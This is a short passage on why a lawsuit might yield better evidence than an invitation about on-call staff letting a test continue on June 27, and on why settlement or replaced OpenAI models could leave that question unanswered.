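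A lawsuit can produce better evidence than an invitation because a court can order a party to hand over documents and witnesses to testify under oath. Lawyers could ask the on-call staff why they let the test continue on June 27 and compare their answers with messages from that day. But a lawsuit is slow and meant to decide liability, so the parties may settle before anyone answers that question in public. By the time it ends, OpenAI will probably have replaced the models and much of the software involved.
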